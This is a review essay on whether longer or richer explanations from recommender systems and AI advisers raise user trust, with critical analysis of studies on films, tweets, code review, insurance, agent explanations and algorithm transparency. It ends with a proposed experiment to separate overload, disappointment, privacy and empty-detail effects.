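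The lack of an effect on film ratings is some evidence that explanations don't improve perceived recommendation quality. But the catalogue contained only 100 popular films, such as *Forrest Gump* and *Jurassic Park*, so many participants had probably seen the ones they were recommended. A two-sentence explanation is unlikely to change someone's opinion of a film they have already seen. Average ratings were also high in every group, including the one with no explanation, which left little room for improvement.

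### Separating length from content

Most of these studies changed the content of explanations along with their length, but Feng and colleagues kept length similar and still found that content mattered. In their study of coffee and hotels, Halimeh and colleagues checked whether differences in length explained people's choices and found no significant effect of word count. Explanations that stated the sustainability information plainly averaged 29 words and ones that mentioned only the user's preferences averaged 34, and neither moved people toward the sustainable option.

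Combining two kinds of explanation can help. In *When recommendations are explainable* (2026), 277 participants saw explanations of a particular recommendation, explanations of how the system works in general, both, or neither. Those who saw both scored higher than those who saw neither on understanding, trust and attitude toward the recommender. Eye-tracking data suggested that the combined explanation improved understanding partly by attracting more attention. Adding illustrations could reduce the benefits of the combined explanation.

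This seems to conflict with the poor results for Manderlier and colleagues' combined explanations. The results may differ because explaining one recommendation and explaining the whole system give users different information, while two reasons for the same film can interfere with each other. Comparing both kinds of information with no explanation is also an easier test, because either kind alone might have produced better results than the control.

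### Trust and agreement in code review

Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, measured what people said and did at three levels of explanation. Code review means deciding whether to accept a proposed change to a program. An AI reviewer gives advice on one decision, while a recommender usually chooses from a catalogue, but the question of how much to explain is similar.

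The 34 participants each reviewed nine real code changes with advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. They saw three changes at each level and rated their trust on a five-point scale after each set.

| Level | What participants saw | Average length | Trust | Agreement with the AI | Time per change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | "Accept" or "reject" | — | 3.41 | 67% | 164 seconds |
| Some | The advice and a list of review comments | 320 words | 3.77 | 89% | 148 seconds |
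| Full | The same, plus explanations attached to highlighted code | 793 words | 3.99 | 77% | 166 seconds |

Gao and colleagues propose that trust rises with detail while agreement peaks in the middle. They suggest that a detailed explanation makes the AI seem more credible but also gives people more to disagree with. One participant found the AI's argument plausible but thought it contradicted the final advice, and decided against the AI. All the written comments doubting the AI's reasoning came from the full level of detail.

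There is good evidence that trust is higher with a full explanation than with none. But neither of the two smaller increases in detail had a significant effect on trust after Gao and colleagues corrected for making three comparisons.

The evidence for a peak in agreement is somewhat stronger. The rise from none to some was significant (p < 0.001), and the fall from some to full had a p-value of 0.021 before correction and 0.063 after it. A test for a peak requires both comparisons to be significant, so the uncorrected values would have been enough if the researchers had predicted a peak in advance. But they had predicted only that agreement would differ between levels, and they present the peak as a hypothesis for future work.

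Two details of the experiment make the peak harder to interpret. Because of a programming error, some code changes appeared more often with some levels of explanation than with others, so part of the difference could come from the code. The AI's advice also always matched the project's real decision, so anyone who disagreed with it was wrong by that standard, and the experiment couldn't show whether closer scrutiny helped people catch bad advice.

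Few participants probably read the full explanations from start to finish. At 240 words a minute, reading 793 words would take about 200 seconds, which is longer than participants spent on the whole task, including reading the code. They also had to hover over the highlighted code to see each detailed explanation. Trust may have risen partly because people could see that an explanation was there, whether or not they read it.

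### The studies side by side

The table lists what each study compared and how the results changed as the amount of explanation increased. "Not compared" means that the researchers didn't measure trust or didn't report comparing it between amounts of explanation.

| Study | Amounts compared | People | Trust | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesmi and colleagues, tweets | Three levels | 31 | No clear change | Perceived efficiency fell; perceived effectiveness fell at the top level |
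| Guesmi and colleagues, profiles | Three levels | The same 31 | No clear change | Perceived efficiency fell |
| Nizette and colleagues, health plans | 55 or 120 words | 249 | Not compared | Perceived understanding and assurance rose |
| Nizette and colleagues, car insurance | 53 or 398 words | 235 | Not compared | Both rose when the text appeared automatically; understanding didn't rise behind a button |
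| *Finding Paths for Explainable MOOC Recommendation* | Paths of two, four or six links | 23 | Not compared | The longest path was the least popular |
| Wardatzky and colleagues | A one-sentence reason or four richer types | 216 | Not compared | Overall ratings rose; perceived recommendation quality differed between types |
| *From latent factors to language* | None, one source of information or two | 326 | No clear difference between explanations | Film ratings didn't change; satisfaction was lower with two sources |
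| *When recommendations are explainable* | None, one kind of explanation or two | 277 | Higher with two kinds than with none | Understanding and attitude also improved |
| Gao and colleagues, code review | None, some or full | 34 | Rose from none to full | Agreement with the AI was highest in the middle |

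## Which users and which products call for more detail?

An unchanged average can hide differences between people. Researchers have looked for such differences across many personal traits and a few kinds of product. They have reported quite a few, but none is reliable enough for a designer to predict who wants more detail.

A trait matters here only if it changes the effect of detail, which statisticians call an interaction. Suppose people who love thinking rate their trust at 4.0 with a short explanation and 4.3 with a long one, while other people rate theirs at 3.0 and 3.3. The groups differ by a point, but both gain 0.3 from the longer explanation, so the designer should show it to everyone. If the longer explanation instead lowered the other people's trust to 2.7, the designer would have a reason to give the groups different explanations.

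### An early result from music

Researchers have most often connected explanations with the trait need for cognition, a person's tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking. In *To Explain or not to Explain* (2019), Millecamp, Htun and colleagues tested a music recommender with and without explanations. Users could open an explanation with a "Why?" button and expand it with another button.

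Millecamp and colleagues found that explanations of song recommendations helped people with a low need for cognition more than people who enjoy thinking hard, and could make the latter less confident. Perhaps they were already comparing the songs for themselves, and the explanation gave them something new to doubt. But the experiment compared explanations with no explanations, so it doesn't show how much detail either group needs.

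### Six traits and three levels of detail

Chatti and colleagues studied the amount of detail directly, using the RIMA participants' ratings of three levels of explanation for recommended tweets. The 31 participants also described themselves on six traits, by rating statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems." The researchers then tested whether each trait changed the effect of detail on each of seven outcomes. They found six significant interactions:

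| Trait | Outcome | Pattern | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for cognition | Satisfaction | Keen thinkers liked the advanced level least | 0.033 |
| Familiarity with visualizations | Trust | Trust rose with each level among people less used to charts, but was highest at the intermediate level among people more used to them | 0.034 |
| Personal innovativeness (openness to new technology) | Scrutability | Less innovative people rated the advanced level lowest | 0.039 |
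| Personal innovativeness | Effectiveness | The same | 0.030 |
| Personal innovativeness | Efficiency | The same | 0.048 |
| Technical expertise | Efficiency | Experts found the basic and intermediate levels more efficient than other people did | 0.047 |

The other two traits, a general tendency to trust and knowledge of Twitter, made no significant difference.

Chatti and colleagues conclude that the right level of detail for a recommender's explanation depends on the user and on what the explanation is for, and that no universal rule, such as Kizilcec's "not too little and not too much", holds for recommenders.

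The result for people with a high need for cognition surprised the researchers, since people who enjoy complexity ought to like the most complex explanation. The participants' comments suggest a reason. Of the 15 comments criticizing the advanced explanation, 12 came from this group. They complained about the tiny text and the generic example, which did "not differ from tweet to tweet". People with a low need for cognition probably didn't read the explanation closely enough to be bothered by these problems.

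People familiar with charts had similar complaints. One gave the advanced explanation, the most detailed version, a bad review because it left out the actual formulas and the complete data. Keen thinkers who rate the advanced level low may therefore want better information rather than less.

The pattern for trust is also the reverse of what the inverted-U hypothesis predicts. If trust falls when an explanation becomes too hard to follow, it should fall first among people who aren't used to charts. In this study, their trust kept rising with more detail, while more experienced people's trust peaked at a medium level of detail. The generic example could explain this too, because experienced readers are more likely to notice that it contains none of their own data.

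### Could chance explain the six results?

With six traits and seven outcomes, Chatti and colleagues tested 42 interactions. If none of them were real, about 42 × 0.05 = 2.1 would still be significant at the 5% level. They found six. If the tests were independent, the probability of getting at least six by chance would be one minus the probability of getting five or fewer:

1 − [P(0) + P(1) + P(2) + P(3) + P(4) + P(5)], where P(k) = C(42, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(42−k)

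C(42, k) is the number of ways to choose k tests out of 42. The probabilities in the brackets are about 0.116, 0.256, 0.277, 0.194, 0.100 and 0.040, which add up to 0.983. The answer is therefore about 0.017, or 1.7%.

The true probability is higher than 1.7% because the tests weren't independent, so the evidence that at least some of the effects are real is weaker than it looks. The same 31 people answered all seven questions about each explanation, and someone annoyed by small print will probably mark it down on several of them. If such people happened to score low on innovativeness, that one coincidence would produce several significant results, and three of the six results do involve innovativeness. Calculating the true probability would require the original data.

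The p-values are also suspiciously high. All six lie between 0.030 and 0.048, whereas a strict correction for 42 tests would require a p-value below 0.05 / 42, or about 0.0012. (The published test statistic for effectiveness implies 0.020 instead of 0.030, which is still far above that threshold.) Real effects usually produce some much smaller p-values. In a study with 80% power, only about 8% of significant results would fall between 0.03 and 0.05, compared with 40% if there were no effect. Six out of six in that range would be unusual even if there were no real effects, but far more unusual if the study had good power to detect real ones.

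A study of 31 people is very unlikely to have had good power to detect an interaction between a trait and the level of detail. If the participants were split at the median of the trait into groups of 15 and 16, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction only if the effect of detail differed between the groups by at least about 0.77 points on a five-point scale. This estimate uses the same assumptions as the earlier sample-size calculations (a standard deviation of 0.85 and a correlation of 0.6). Detecting a difference of 0.25 points would take about 290 people. The researchers analyzed exact trait scores, which is somewhat more efficient than splitting the group, but 31 people would still be far too few to reliably detect a difference that small.

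The studies in the previous section also found no good evidence that a middle level of explanation suits everyone, so the case against a universal level doesn't depend on these six results. But the more specific claim that designers should match the level to the user's traits holds only if the interactions between traits and level are real.

### The same people, with the opposite preference

Guesmi, Chatti and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining User Models with Different Levels of Detail for Transparent Recommendation*, ran the same analysis on explanations of the interest profile. Eight of the 42 interactions were significant, and five of those involved familiarity with visualizations. The strongest was between innovativeness and perceived transparency, but its p-value of about 0.0013 was slightly above the strict threshold.

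The two 2022 papers and the 2021 RIMA paper appear to report on the same participants, so agreement among their results isn't independent confirmation. Both 2022 papers describe 31 people with an average age of 32 who took an average of 48.09 minutes, and the 2021 paper matches them.

Traits mostly did not work the same way in both sets of explanations. People with a high need for cognition liked the advanced explanation of the tweets least, but they preferred the advanced explanation of their profile to the basic one. People with a low need for cognition preferred the basic explanation of the profile. A designer would therefore have reason to give people with a high need for cognition the most detail based on the profile results, but not based on the tweet results.

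If the lists of six and eight significant results were unrelated, they would share about 1.1 pairs of trait and outcome on average (6 × 8 / 42). They share two, and an overlap at least that large would happen by chance about a third of the time. One shared pair is need for cognition and satisfaction, where keen thinkers' preference reversed. The other is familiarity with visualizations and trust. In both sets of results, people used to charts were less impressed by the advanced explanation, which used a generic example each time.

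Trust among people familiar with charts is therefore the one result worth following up. Guesmi and colleagues say they plan to build an advanced explanation that uses each person's own data, which is the obvious test. If experienced users trusted it more than the intermediate explanation, the problem would have been the example, not the amount of detail.

Chatti and colleagues suggest turning results like these into rules that link a goal and a type of user to a level of detail, so that a recommender could choose the level automatically. But their example rule gives advanced explanations to people with a high need for cognition, which contradicts their own results for the tweets, so the rules need more work before anyone builds such a system.

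### What other researchers have found about users

Wardatzky and colleagues surveyed 124 papers from 2017 to 2022 for evidence on user characteristics. Only 31 tested whether a characteristic changed how people responded to explanations. Researchers recorded participants' ages in 114 studies but tested the effect of age in only four. The survey produced 165 findings, but no more than five studies examined any one combination of characteristic and outcome.

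For trust, 12 findings showed an effect of a user characteristic and 12 showed none. Chance alone would produce far fewer positive results, but Wardatzky and colleagues point out that researchers are more likely to report significant ones. Most findings are also about the style or format of explanations, so they don't show which users want more detail.

The evidence on need for cognition mostly shows no effect, with mixed results for transparency and for people's ratings of the explanation's quality. However, 12 of the 17 findings come from the two RIMA papers, which studied the same 31 people. All 13 findings on personal innovativeness also come from these papers. Wardatzky and colleagues report that the two papers contradict each other on innovativeness for several outcomes, but these contradictions reflect the same people reacting differently to two sets of explanations.

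The survey's tables also omit some of the RIMA results. They show no effect of need for cognition on satisfaction in either paper, although both papers report one, and it is the only interaction that went in the same direction in both. The tables also leave out the interaction between familiarity with visualizations and trust that Chatti and colleagues found for tweets.

Results are more consistent for social awareness, roughly how attentive a person is to others. Every study that tested it found an effect on trust and on transparency. Most of these findings come from one team's work on hotels, including *Explaining Review-Based Recommendations* by Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler. The explanations summarized other customers' opinions, so it makes sense that they worked differently for people who pay more attention to others. The trait might not matter for explanations based on a user's own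 viewing history.

Other conflicts seem to depend on the details of the explanation. In a study by Kouki and colleagues, familiarity with charts affected what people thought of a Venn diagram but not of a tree-shaped diagram from the same recommender. Coba and colleagues found that a habit of always searching for the best possible option affected how people rated explanations in an eye-tracking study but not in an online one. When Nelekar and colleagues repeated an Australian team's study with participants in India, they found that extraversion affected how persuasive the explanations were, an effect the Australian team had not found.

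Few studies included many people over 60 or without a degree, though these groups might most need different explanations. The typical participant was a well-educated person in their twenties or thirties, and about 44% of those whose country Wardatzky and colleagues could identify lived in the United States. Ma and colleagues compared education levels and found higher trust among undergraduates than among graduate students, but that result is weak evidence about people who left school at 16.

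### Charts, sentences and personality

*Visual or Textual* (Ain, Chatti and colleagues, 2026) tested again whether users' traits matter. Its recommender suggests videos and articles about concepts that a student has marked as hard to understand. Each of the 54 participants used it with visual explanations, such as colored bands and bar charts, and with written ones that contained the same information.

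Visual explanations increased trust from 5.28 to 5.64 on a seven-point scale (p = 0.007) and satisfaction from 4.01 to 4.21 on a five-point scale (p = 0.014). Perceived transparency and control didn't change significantly. Users' need for cognition, familiarity with visualizations and technical expertise didn't significantly change any of these effects.

Four other interactions were significant, including one in which conscientious people gained more trust from the visual version. But Ain and colleagues tested ten traits on four outcomes, so about two of the 40 interactions would be significant by chance. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least four would be about 14%. The researchers say that their results remained significant after a correction for multiple tests, but these four, with test statistics between 2.07 and 2.23, could not have remained significant after a correction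 covering all 40. They conclude that tailoring the format to personality may be unnecessary.

They suggest that traits mattered little because the explanations were simple. This is plausible and would fit the RIMA results, where much of the disagreement was about the advanced level. If so, designers may need to worry about differences between users only when the explanations are difficult. But the experiment compared formats and kept the amount of information the same, so it can't test this.

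In interviews, 36 of the 54 participants thought the most detailed explanation was unnecessary for deciding whether to watch a video. This explanation listed every key phrase in the video and how closely each matched the student's concepts. The researchers had already dropped explanations of the algorithm from this system because most RIMA users found them too technical or unnecessary.

Some participants nevertheless trusted the written version more because they thought it told them more. One said it "doesn't feel like it's hiding anything", although the charts contained the same information. People can therefore feel they are getting more detail when only the format has changed, so it is harder to tell from what they say they want how much detail to give them.

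Ain and colleagues recommend an amount of explanation that is "not too little and not too much", a phrase that Chatti and colleagues, including Ain, had rejected as a universal rule four years earlier. The new experiment doesn't support reviving that rule, because it never varied the amount of explanation. Two-thirds of the participants rejected one long list, which is a good reason to leave out that list but doesn't identify a middle level that would suit most users.

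### Restaurants, tours and apartments

How much explanation users want may depend more on the product than on their personality. Marketing researchers use the term "involvement" for how important a decision is to the buyer. Involvement is higher for an apartment than for lunch, because someone may live with a bad apartment for years instead of wasting an hour and a few euros. People presumably want more explanation when more is at stake.

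In 2023, Tran, Felfernig and colleagues tested this in *User Needs for Explanations of Recommendations* with 553 people, mostly students in Vietnam and Austria. Each participant received one recommendation for a restaurant (low involvement), a short tour (average) or rented accommodation (high). After rating it, they could click a button to see why the system had recommended it.

The type of product made no significant difference to how many people clicked (p = 0.655). Averaged over the study's three kinds of explanation, the share who clicked was about 64% for restaurants, 62% for tours and 59% for accommodation. If anything, people were slightly less curious about accommodation, the more important decision. With around 184 people per product, accommodation is unlikely to have raised the share by more than about 4 percentage points over restaurants.

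Tran and colleagues do see a difference in who clicked. The table shows the share of people who opened the explanation, grouped by how they had rated the recommendation:

| Rating of the recommendation | Restaurants | Tours | Accommodation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 44% | 42% | 67% |
| 2 | 53% | 50% | 79% |
| 3 | 58% | 46% | 45% |
| 4 | 68% | 68% | 60% |
| 5 (highest) | 64% | 60% | 61% |

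For accommodation, people who disliked the recommendation seemed more likely to ask why they had received it, while for restaurants and tours, people who liked it seemed more likely to ask. The researchers suggest that people investigate a bad recommendation when the decision is important but ignore it when the decision is minor.

None of the three patterns was statistically significant, and the groups at the bottom of the scale may have been tiny. Each figure is an average of three percentages, one for each kind of explanation. For example, the 41.667% behind the lowest figure for tours could be the average of one person in four, one in two and one in two. The researchers' earlier study of films also suggests the opposite. Choosing a film is a minor decision, yet people in that study looked at explanations more often when they were less satisfied.

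The idea that dissatisfied people want more explanation still has some support elsewhere. It fits Kizilcec's argument that disappointed people look for reasons, and one RIMA participant said they might want more detail "when something goes wrong". If this is right, the same person may want a short explanation for one recommendation and a long one for another, and a personality questionnaire couldn't predict which.

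Tran and colleagues found clearer differences in the kind of explanation people preferred. For restaurants, people were most satisfied with the system when the explanation compared predicted ratings in a bar chart. For tours, people best understood explanations that showed how a suggestion resembled tours they had already chosen. For accommodation, the differences were not significant. Only people who had chosen to open an explanation answered these questions, so the results may not apply to those who skipped it.

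Opening an explanation is also a poor measure of how much detail someone wants, because a person may be satisfied after one line or may want much more than the explanation provides. The stakes were the same for every participant, since the researchers had invented the apartments and no one was going to rent them. Someone about to sign a two-year lease might behave very differently.

Nizette and colleagues varied explanation length in experiments on health plans and car insurance, and longer explanations improved perceived understanding for both. But neither experiment included a cheap product for comparison, so the benefit might be just as large for minor purchases. To test this, researchers would have to show short and long explanations for both a minor and a major purchase. Detecting a difference of 0.25 points in the effect of length between the two products would take about 1,450 people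 if each saw only one version, more than two and a half times as many as Tran and colleagues had.

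## Why would extra explanation lower trust?

Few of the experiments described so far found a clear fall in trust when an explanation got longer. What could cause a fall still matters, because different causes need different remedies. A designer can shorten an explanation that is too long, but a one-line explanation will lower trust just as much as a long one if it reveals that a shop reads its customers' messages.

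Suppose Dana opens a detailed explanation of *The Salt Harbour* and trusts the film service less afterwards. There are at least five possible reasons:

- Overload: the explanation was hard work, and she came away feeling that she understood less.
- Disappointment with the method: she understood the explanation perfectly well, but had expected something cleverer than an average of two films.
- Unwelcome facts about data: she didn't know that the service records which films she finishes.
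- A reminder of a bad result: she already disliked the suggestion, and the explanation made her think about it again.
- Empty detail: the text was long but could have been about anyone, so she suspected the service of hiding something.

Only overload is purely a matter of amount.

### Too much to take in

If overload is the cause, mental effort should rise with the level of detail, while perceived understanding and trust fall. What the extra detail is about shouldn't matter much, and people in a hurry should lose trust first.

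Margondai and Mouloua (2026), in *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, turn this idea into a mathematical model. The model is about a user's sense of control over a decision, not trust, and they argue that too much explanation does harm even when people trust the AI. On average, the sense of control grows or shrinks at a rate that depends on I, the level of explanation from 0 to 5:

rate = 0.10 − 0.05 × I − 0.01 × I²

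At explanation level 1, users' sense of control changes at a rate of 0.04, so they slowly feel more in control. At level 4 the rate is −0.26, and a typical user gives up on the AI after about 25 minutes. The rate turns from positive to negative at about level 1.5. In the model's simulations, the best policy gives users detail while they feel in control and stops when they don't.

The model is not evidence that people behave this way. The simulations had no human participants and used the same equations as the predictions, so the match between the two mainly shows that the arithmetic is right. Margondai and Mouloua also chose the settings to reproduce a peak at a moderate level of explanation. Even the position of that peak is doubtful, because they report that decisions are best at level 2, but their formula for decision quality, 10 × I × exp(−0.04 × I²), peaks at about 3.5.

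The cited experiments provide less support for this than suggested. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) is cited as finding that high levels of explanation overwhelmed people, but its experiment didn't vary the level of explanation in that way. Its 199 participants replaced high-carbohydrate ingredients in pictures of meals, and most of the versions with AI help differed in when the help appeared: immediately, on request, after a 30-second wait, or after the participant had made a first choice. One version added a line about how confident the AI was, but its ratings of trust and difficulty didn't differ significantly from those for the same explanation without the line.

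Margondai and Mouloua also cite Wanner, Herm and colleagues (2021), in *Stop Ordering Machine Learning Algorithms by Their Explainability!*, for a study in which physicians did much better with explanations of single predictions than with explanations of the whole model. But Wanner and colleagues studied how users perceive the trade-off between performance and explainability in five common algorithms. The figures match a different experiment by Herm (2023), in *Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load*, whose participants were 246 medical students. They had to decide whether chest X-rays showed Covid-19:

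| Explanation | Median mental effort (1 to 7) | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 49% | 73 seconds |
| How the model works overall | 5 | 55% | 52 seconds |
| Similar X-rays | 4 | 68% | 60 seconds |
| Why the model made this prediction | 2 | 87% | 35 seconds |

The overview of the whole model contained the most information and was among the most demanding explanations, which fits the overload account. But working with the overview still took less effort than working with no explanation. Students without an explanation did about as well as they would have by guessing, so they had plenty to gain from any help. Herm compared different kinds of explanation, not different amounts of the same kind, and didn't measure trust.

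Other studies also suggest that explanations tend to make a task easier. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), 213 people worked with an algorithm that searches for good settings. They reported less mental demand with any of three explanation formats than with no explanation, and two of the formats also reduced effort. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) compared increasingly detailed explanations of AI advice on breast cancer. Concise, relevant explanations showed the most promise for reducing mental load. One version increased the load, which the paper attributes to the new kind of information in it, so content may have mattered here too.

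Some evidence suggests that effort affects trust. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020) found that people who had to evaluate explanations preferred and trusted the less demanding kind. The paper also warns that results from such tasks may not carry over to real decisions, where people are reluctant to make the effort. People who skip a long explanation can't be overloaded by it, which may be why RIMA users found the detailed explanations less efficient without clearly trusting them less.

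### Why did the robot do that?

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) provides some of the most direct evidence on shortening an explanation. BDI agents are programs that choose actions based on beliefs, goals and preferences. For example, one might fetch its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. A full explanation of this action contains six reasons, including that a colleague with a coffee machine was out and that kitchen coffee was preferable to coffee from a shop.

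A contrastive explanation answers a narrower question, such as why the agent fetched its own card instead of borrowing someone else's. It needs only two of the six reasons in the long explanation, that the agent had a card and that it preferred to use its own. Because the short explanation uses only reasons from the long one, comparing them tests the effect of the amount of explanation better than most comparisons do.

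Participants read three scenarios about a robot that makes pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. Winikoff analyzed the answers of 104 people, about 35 for each type of explanation, after excluding 27 whose answers to two sets of trust questions disagreed. The table shows median trust on a five-point scale. The paper gives two values for each full explanation, apparently because one passage swaps the two systems.

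| System | No explanation | Contrastive | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.33 | 3.50 | 3.00 or 3.17 |
| Rescue drone | 3.50 | 3.67 | 3.17 or 3.00 |

People trusted both systems significantly more with contrastive explanations than with full ones (p = 0.009 and 0.042). The difference in trust between full explanations and no explanation wasn't significant for either system, so the results don't establish Winikoff's claim, made in his discussion, that full explanations reduced trust.

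Full explanations did reduce people's belief that the system had done the right thing, but only in two of the six scenarios (p = 0.010 and 0.012). Neither result would remain significant after a strict correction for testing six scenarios, which requires a p-value below about 0.008.

Winikoff suggests that explanations lower trust when they are too long or complex. But people shown the full explanations did not differ significantly from those shown the short ones in how they judged the level of detail, and they rated their own understanding significantly lower in only one scenario. With groups of this size, the study could reliably detect only differences of about two-thirds of a standard deviation or more, so it may have missed some overload.

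Another possibility is that people liked having all the reasons but disagreed with some of them. At the end, everyone compared the two explanations for each scenario. They preferred the full one in two scenarios, the same two in which it had made people less sure that the system was right. The problem would then be what the reasons were, although a longer list gives people more to object to.

### A method that seems too simple

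People can also lose trust in a system because they understand it. If so, even a short explanation should lower trust, most of all among people who expected something more sophisticated. People should still feel that they understand the system well.

Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues (2021), in *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency*, tested this with 509 people in a preregistered experiment. Participants saw how many units of a product had sold in each of ten periods and forecast the next one. They then saw an algorithm's forecast and could change their own. The researchers calculated how much weight people gave the advice:

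weight on advice = (first forecast − final forecast) / (first forecast − algorithm's forecast)

Someone who first forecasts 800, sees advice of 1,000 and settles on 900 has given the advice a weight of 0.5, or 50%.

One group learned nothing about the algorithm. Another learned that it averaged the last ten periods, and a third learned that it was a neural network and saw its calculations. The two methods produced identical forecasts, so all three groups received the same advice.

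| | No explanation | Average | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived understanding (1 to 7) | 3.65 | 6.36 | 4.64 |
| Weight on advice | 49% | 36% | 56% |
| Average error of final forecast (units) | 111 | 135 | 107 |

People used the average least, even though they understood it best. Use fell from 49% to 36% for the average (p < 0.001) and rose to 56% for the neural network (p = 0.019). The overload account predicts roughly the opposite, since the neural network was much harder to follow.

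Haubitz and colleagues also asked people whether the method was too simple or too complex for the task. Those who found it too simple gave the advice about 15 percentage points less weight for each further point on the seven-point scale. Finding it too complex made no significant difference.

Participants were wrong to distrust the algorithm for being simple. Sales varied randomly around a fixed level, and an average is the best available forecast for data like that. On its own, the algorithm had an average error of 66 units. People who knew that it was an average made errors 21% larger than those of people who knew nothing about how it worked.

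Asking users what they want wouldn't have revealed this problem. The researchers earlier surveyed 450 students in an operations management class, and about 95% said they wanted to know how an algorithm advising them worked. The same class then chose spare parts to stock using advice from a simple rule that picks the parts with the most value for their weight. Students who received an explanation of the rule followed its advice less often than those who didn't.

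The experiment measured the use of advice, which isn't the same as trust. Anyone can work out an average, so some participants may have felt they had already accounted for it in their first forecast. The explanation of the neural network also included more calculations, which people may have taken as a sign of care. That would make the result even harder to reconcile with overload, but it means the method's complexity may not have been the only cause.

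Recommenders may be less vulnerable, because people can't easily check a film against an average in their heads. But many people expect a lot from a service that seems to know their taste. If Dana's service told her "We average the two films you have finished", that short explanation might disappoint her more than the full calculation would, because the calculation looks like more work.

### Facts people would rather not have learned

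An explanation can also lower trust by revealing where a recommendation came from, and its length should hardly matter. "Based on your friends' activity" takes no longer to read than "Based on films you have rated", but the first might make people wonder what else the service monitors. Their trust in its benevolence should fall more than their trust in its competence, since snooping may well produce good recommendations.

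*When Recommender Systems Snoop into Social Media, Users Trust them Less* (Sun, Drivas and colleagues, 2023), the fitness-plan study mentioned earlier, randomly assigned 341 people to one of six ways of personalizing the plans. Some used familiar information, such as demographics or the person's own history, while others used the social media activity of the person or their friends.

Recommendations based on social media worried people about privacy and threatened their sense of identity. A fitness plan based on what their friends do might feel insulting as well as intrusive. People preferred recommendations based on their own preferences.

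Sun and colleagues also let half the participants switch to a different approach. This choice increased trust because people felt more in control and worried less about privacy. A designer who has to disclose an unpopular use of data could therefore build more trust by letting users turn that use off than by shortening the disclosure.

The experiment compared different sources of data, so it doesn't show what would happen if a service used friends' activity without telling users. Each combination of approach and choice had only about 28 people, which makes comparisons between individual approaches imprecise.

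In advertising, Kim, Barasz and John (2019) similarly found that explaining why people were seeing an ad made it less effective when the explanation revealed a use of data they considered unacceptable, such as tracking them on other websites or inferring things they had never stated. When people trusted the platform and the use of data was acceptable, the explanation made the ad more effective. This result concerns persuasion rather than trust, but it shows that the same kind of disclosure can help or harm depending on what it reveals.

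Eslami and colleagues (2018) showed 32 people why they saw certain ads and what advertisers had inferred about them. People preferred explanations that were clear, recognizably linked to who they were, and not creepy. Seeing the inferences also disillusioned some of them, because they had thought the algorithms were much better. Their reaction was closer to disappointment with the method than to worry about privacy, but one disclosure can easily cause both.

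### A second look at a bad result

An explanation of a poor recommendation may keep the user's attention on it. If so, extra explanation should lower trust only among people who disliked the recommendation, and only when it covers that particular result rather than the general procedure.

The disappointed learners in Kizilcec's study fit this account, since they trusted the grading less when they also saw the original grades their classmates had given them. But Springer and Whittaker's study of an emotion meter is a counterexample, because people who disagreed with the meter judged it less harshly when they saw how it had scored each word.

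Evidence from films doesn't support the idea that extra explanation lowers trust mainly by drawing attention to poor matches either. Feng and colleagues describe a study by Silva and colleagues in which 94 people saw generic and personalized explanations of film recommendations. The personalized explanations seemed more effective when the recommendations were less relevant. If attention to a poor match were the main problem, linking the film to the user's tastes should have made the explanations less effective.

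This effect may depend on the type of result. A low grade is a judgment of the learner, while a bad film suggestion is at worst a judgment of the viewer's taste. Someone who gets a bad suggestion may just be curious about what went wrong, and an explanation could help by satisfying that curiosity. This seems the least likely of the five causes for ordinary recommendations, though it may be a real risk for systems that recommend jobs or partners.

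### Long explanations with nothing in them

Extra text can raise expectations that it doesn't meet. If empty detail lowers trust, replacing it with specific information should help even when the explanation stays the same length. Empty detail should also annoy the most careful readers most, as seems to have happened with RIMA's generic example.

Feng and colleagues compared generic and contextualized explanations of about the same length, and only the contextualized ones improved the score that included trust. To produce those, they also gave the language model the user's viewing history and told it to show how the film fitted that history. The benefits were greater among people who were more engaged with the system and already trusted it more, so specific detail may not persuade users who start out suspicious.

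In a study of 97 people by Lubos and colleagues, participants trusted explanations written by a language model more than ones that filled in a fixed template. This seems to be because the model's explanations gave richer context and were more fluently written.

These studies show that specific explanations do better than generic ones, but not that generic explanations do worse than none. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, generic explanations and no explanation did about equally well on the score that included trust. Generic explanations may lower trust only when people have gone looking for an answer. Someone who clicks "Why am I seeing this?" and gets a bland paragraph may feel that the service is avoiding the question.

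### Telling the causes apart

To separate these causes, an experiment would need to vary amount and content independently. Dana's film service could write explanations of about 50 and 400 words, each with one of four kinds of content:

- how the film matches the user's own profile
- how the service calculates the match
- how the service uses friends' viewing
- general praise of the film and the service

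The service would randomly assign each participant one explanation length and one kind of content. It could show only films that it would have suggested both from the user's own history and from friends' viewing, which would keep the explanations true and the recommendations the same. It should give half the participants films with a very high match and half films that barely clear the cut-off, because a reminder of a bad result can do harm only if some results are bad.

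Before seeing anything, participants would say how sophisticated they expect the method to be. Afterwards they would rate their mental effort, perceived understanding and each of the three trusting beliefs. The service would also record how long they spent reading.

| Cause | What the experiment should find | Would the same content in fewer words help? |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | Trust and perceived understanding are lower at 400 words for every kind of content, and effort is higher | Yes |
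| Disappointment with the method | Explaining the calculation lowers trust even at 50 words, mostly among people who expected something cleverer | No |
| Unwelcome facts about data | Mentioning friends' viewing lowers trust at both lengths, especially belief in benevolence | No |
| A reminder of a bad result | Explaining the match lowers trust only among people who got the weaker films | Probably not |
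| Empty detail | Going from 50 to 400 words lowers trust for general praise but not for the user's own match | Somewhat, but specific information would help more |

Several causes could operate at once, and some could offset each other. A 400-word explanation of the match might tire people while also convincing them that the service had paid attention to their tastes. Average trust would then stay the same, but the ratings of effort and understanding would reveal both effects. A second version with a 20-second time limit would test overload more directly, because the limit makes reading harder without changing the text.

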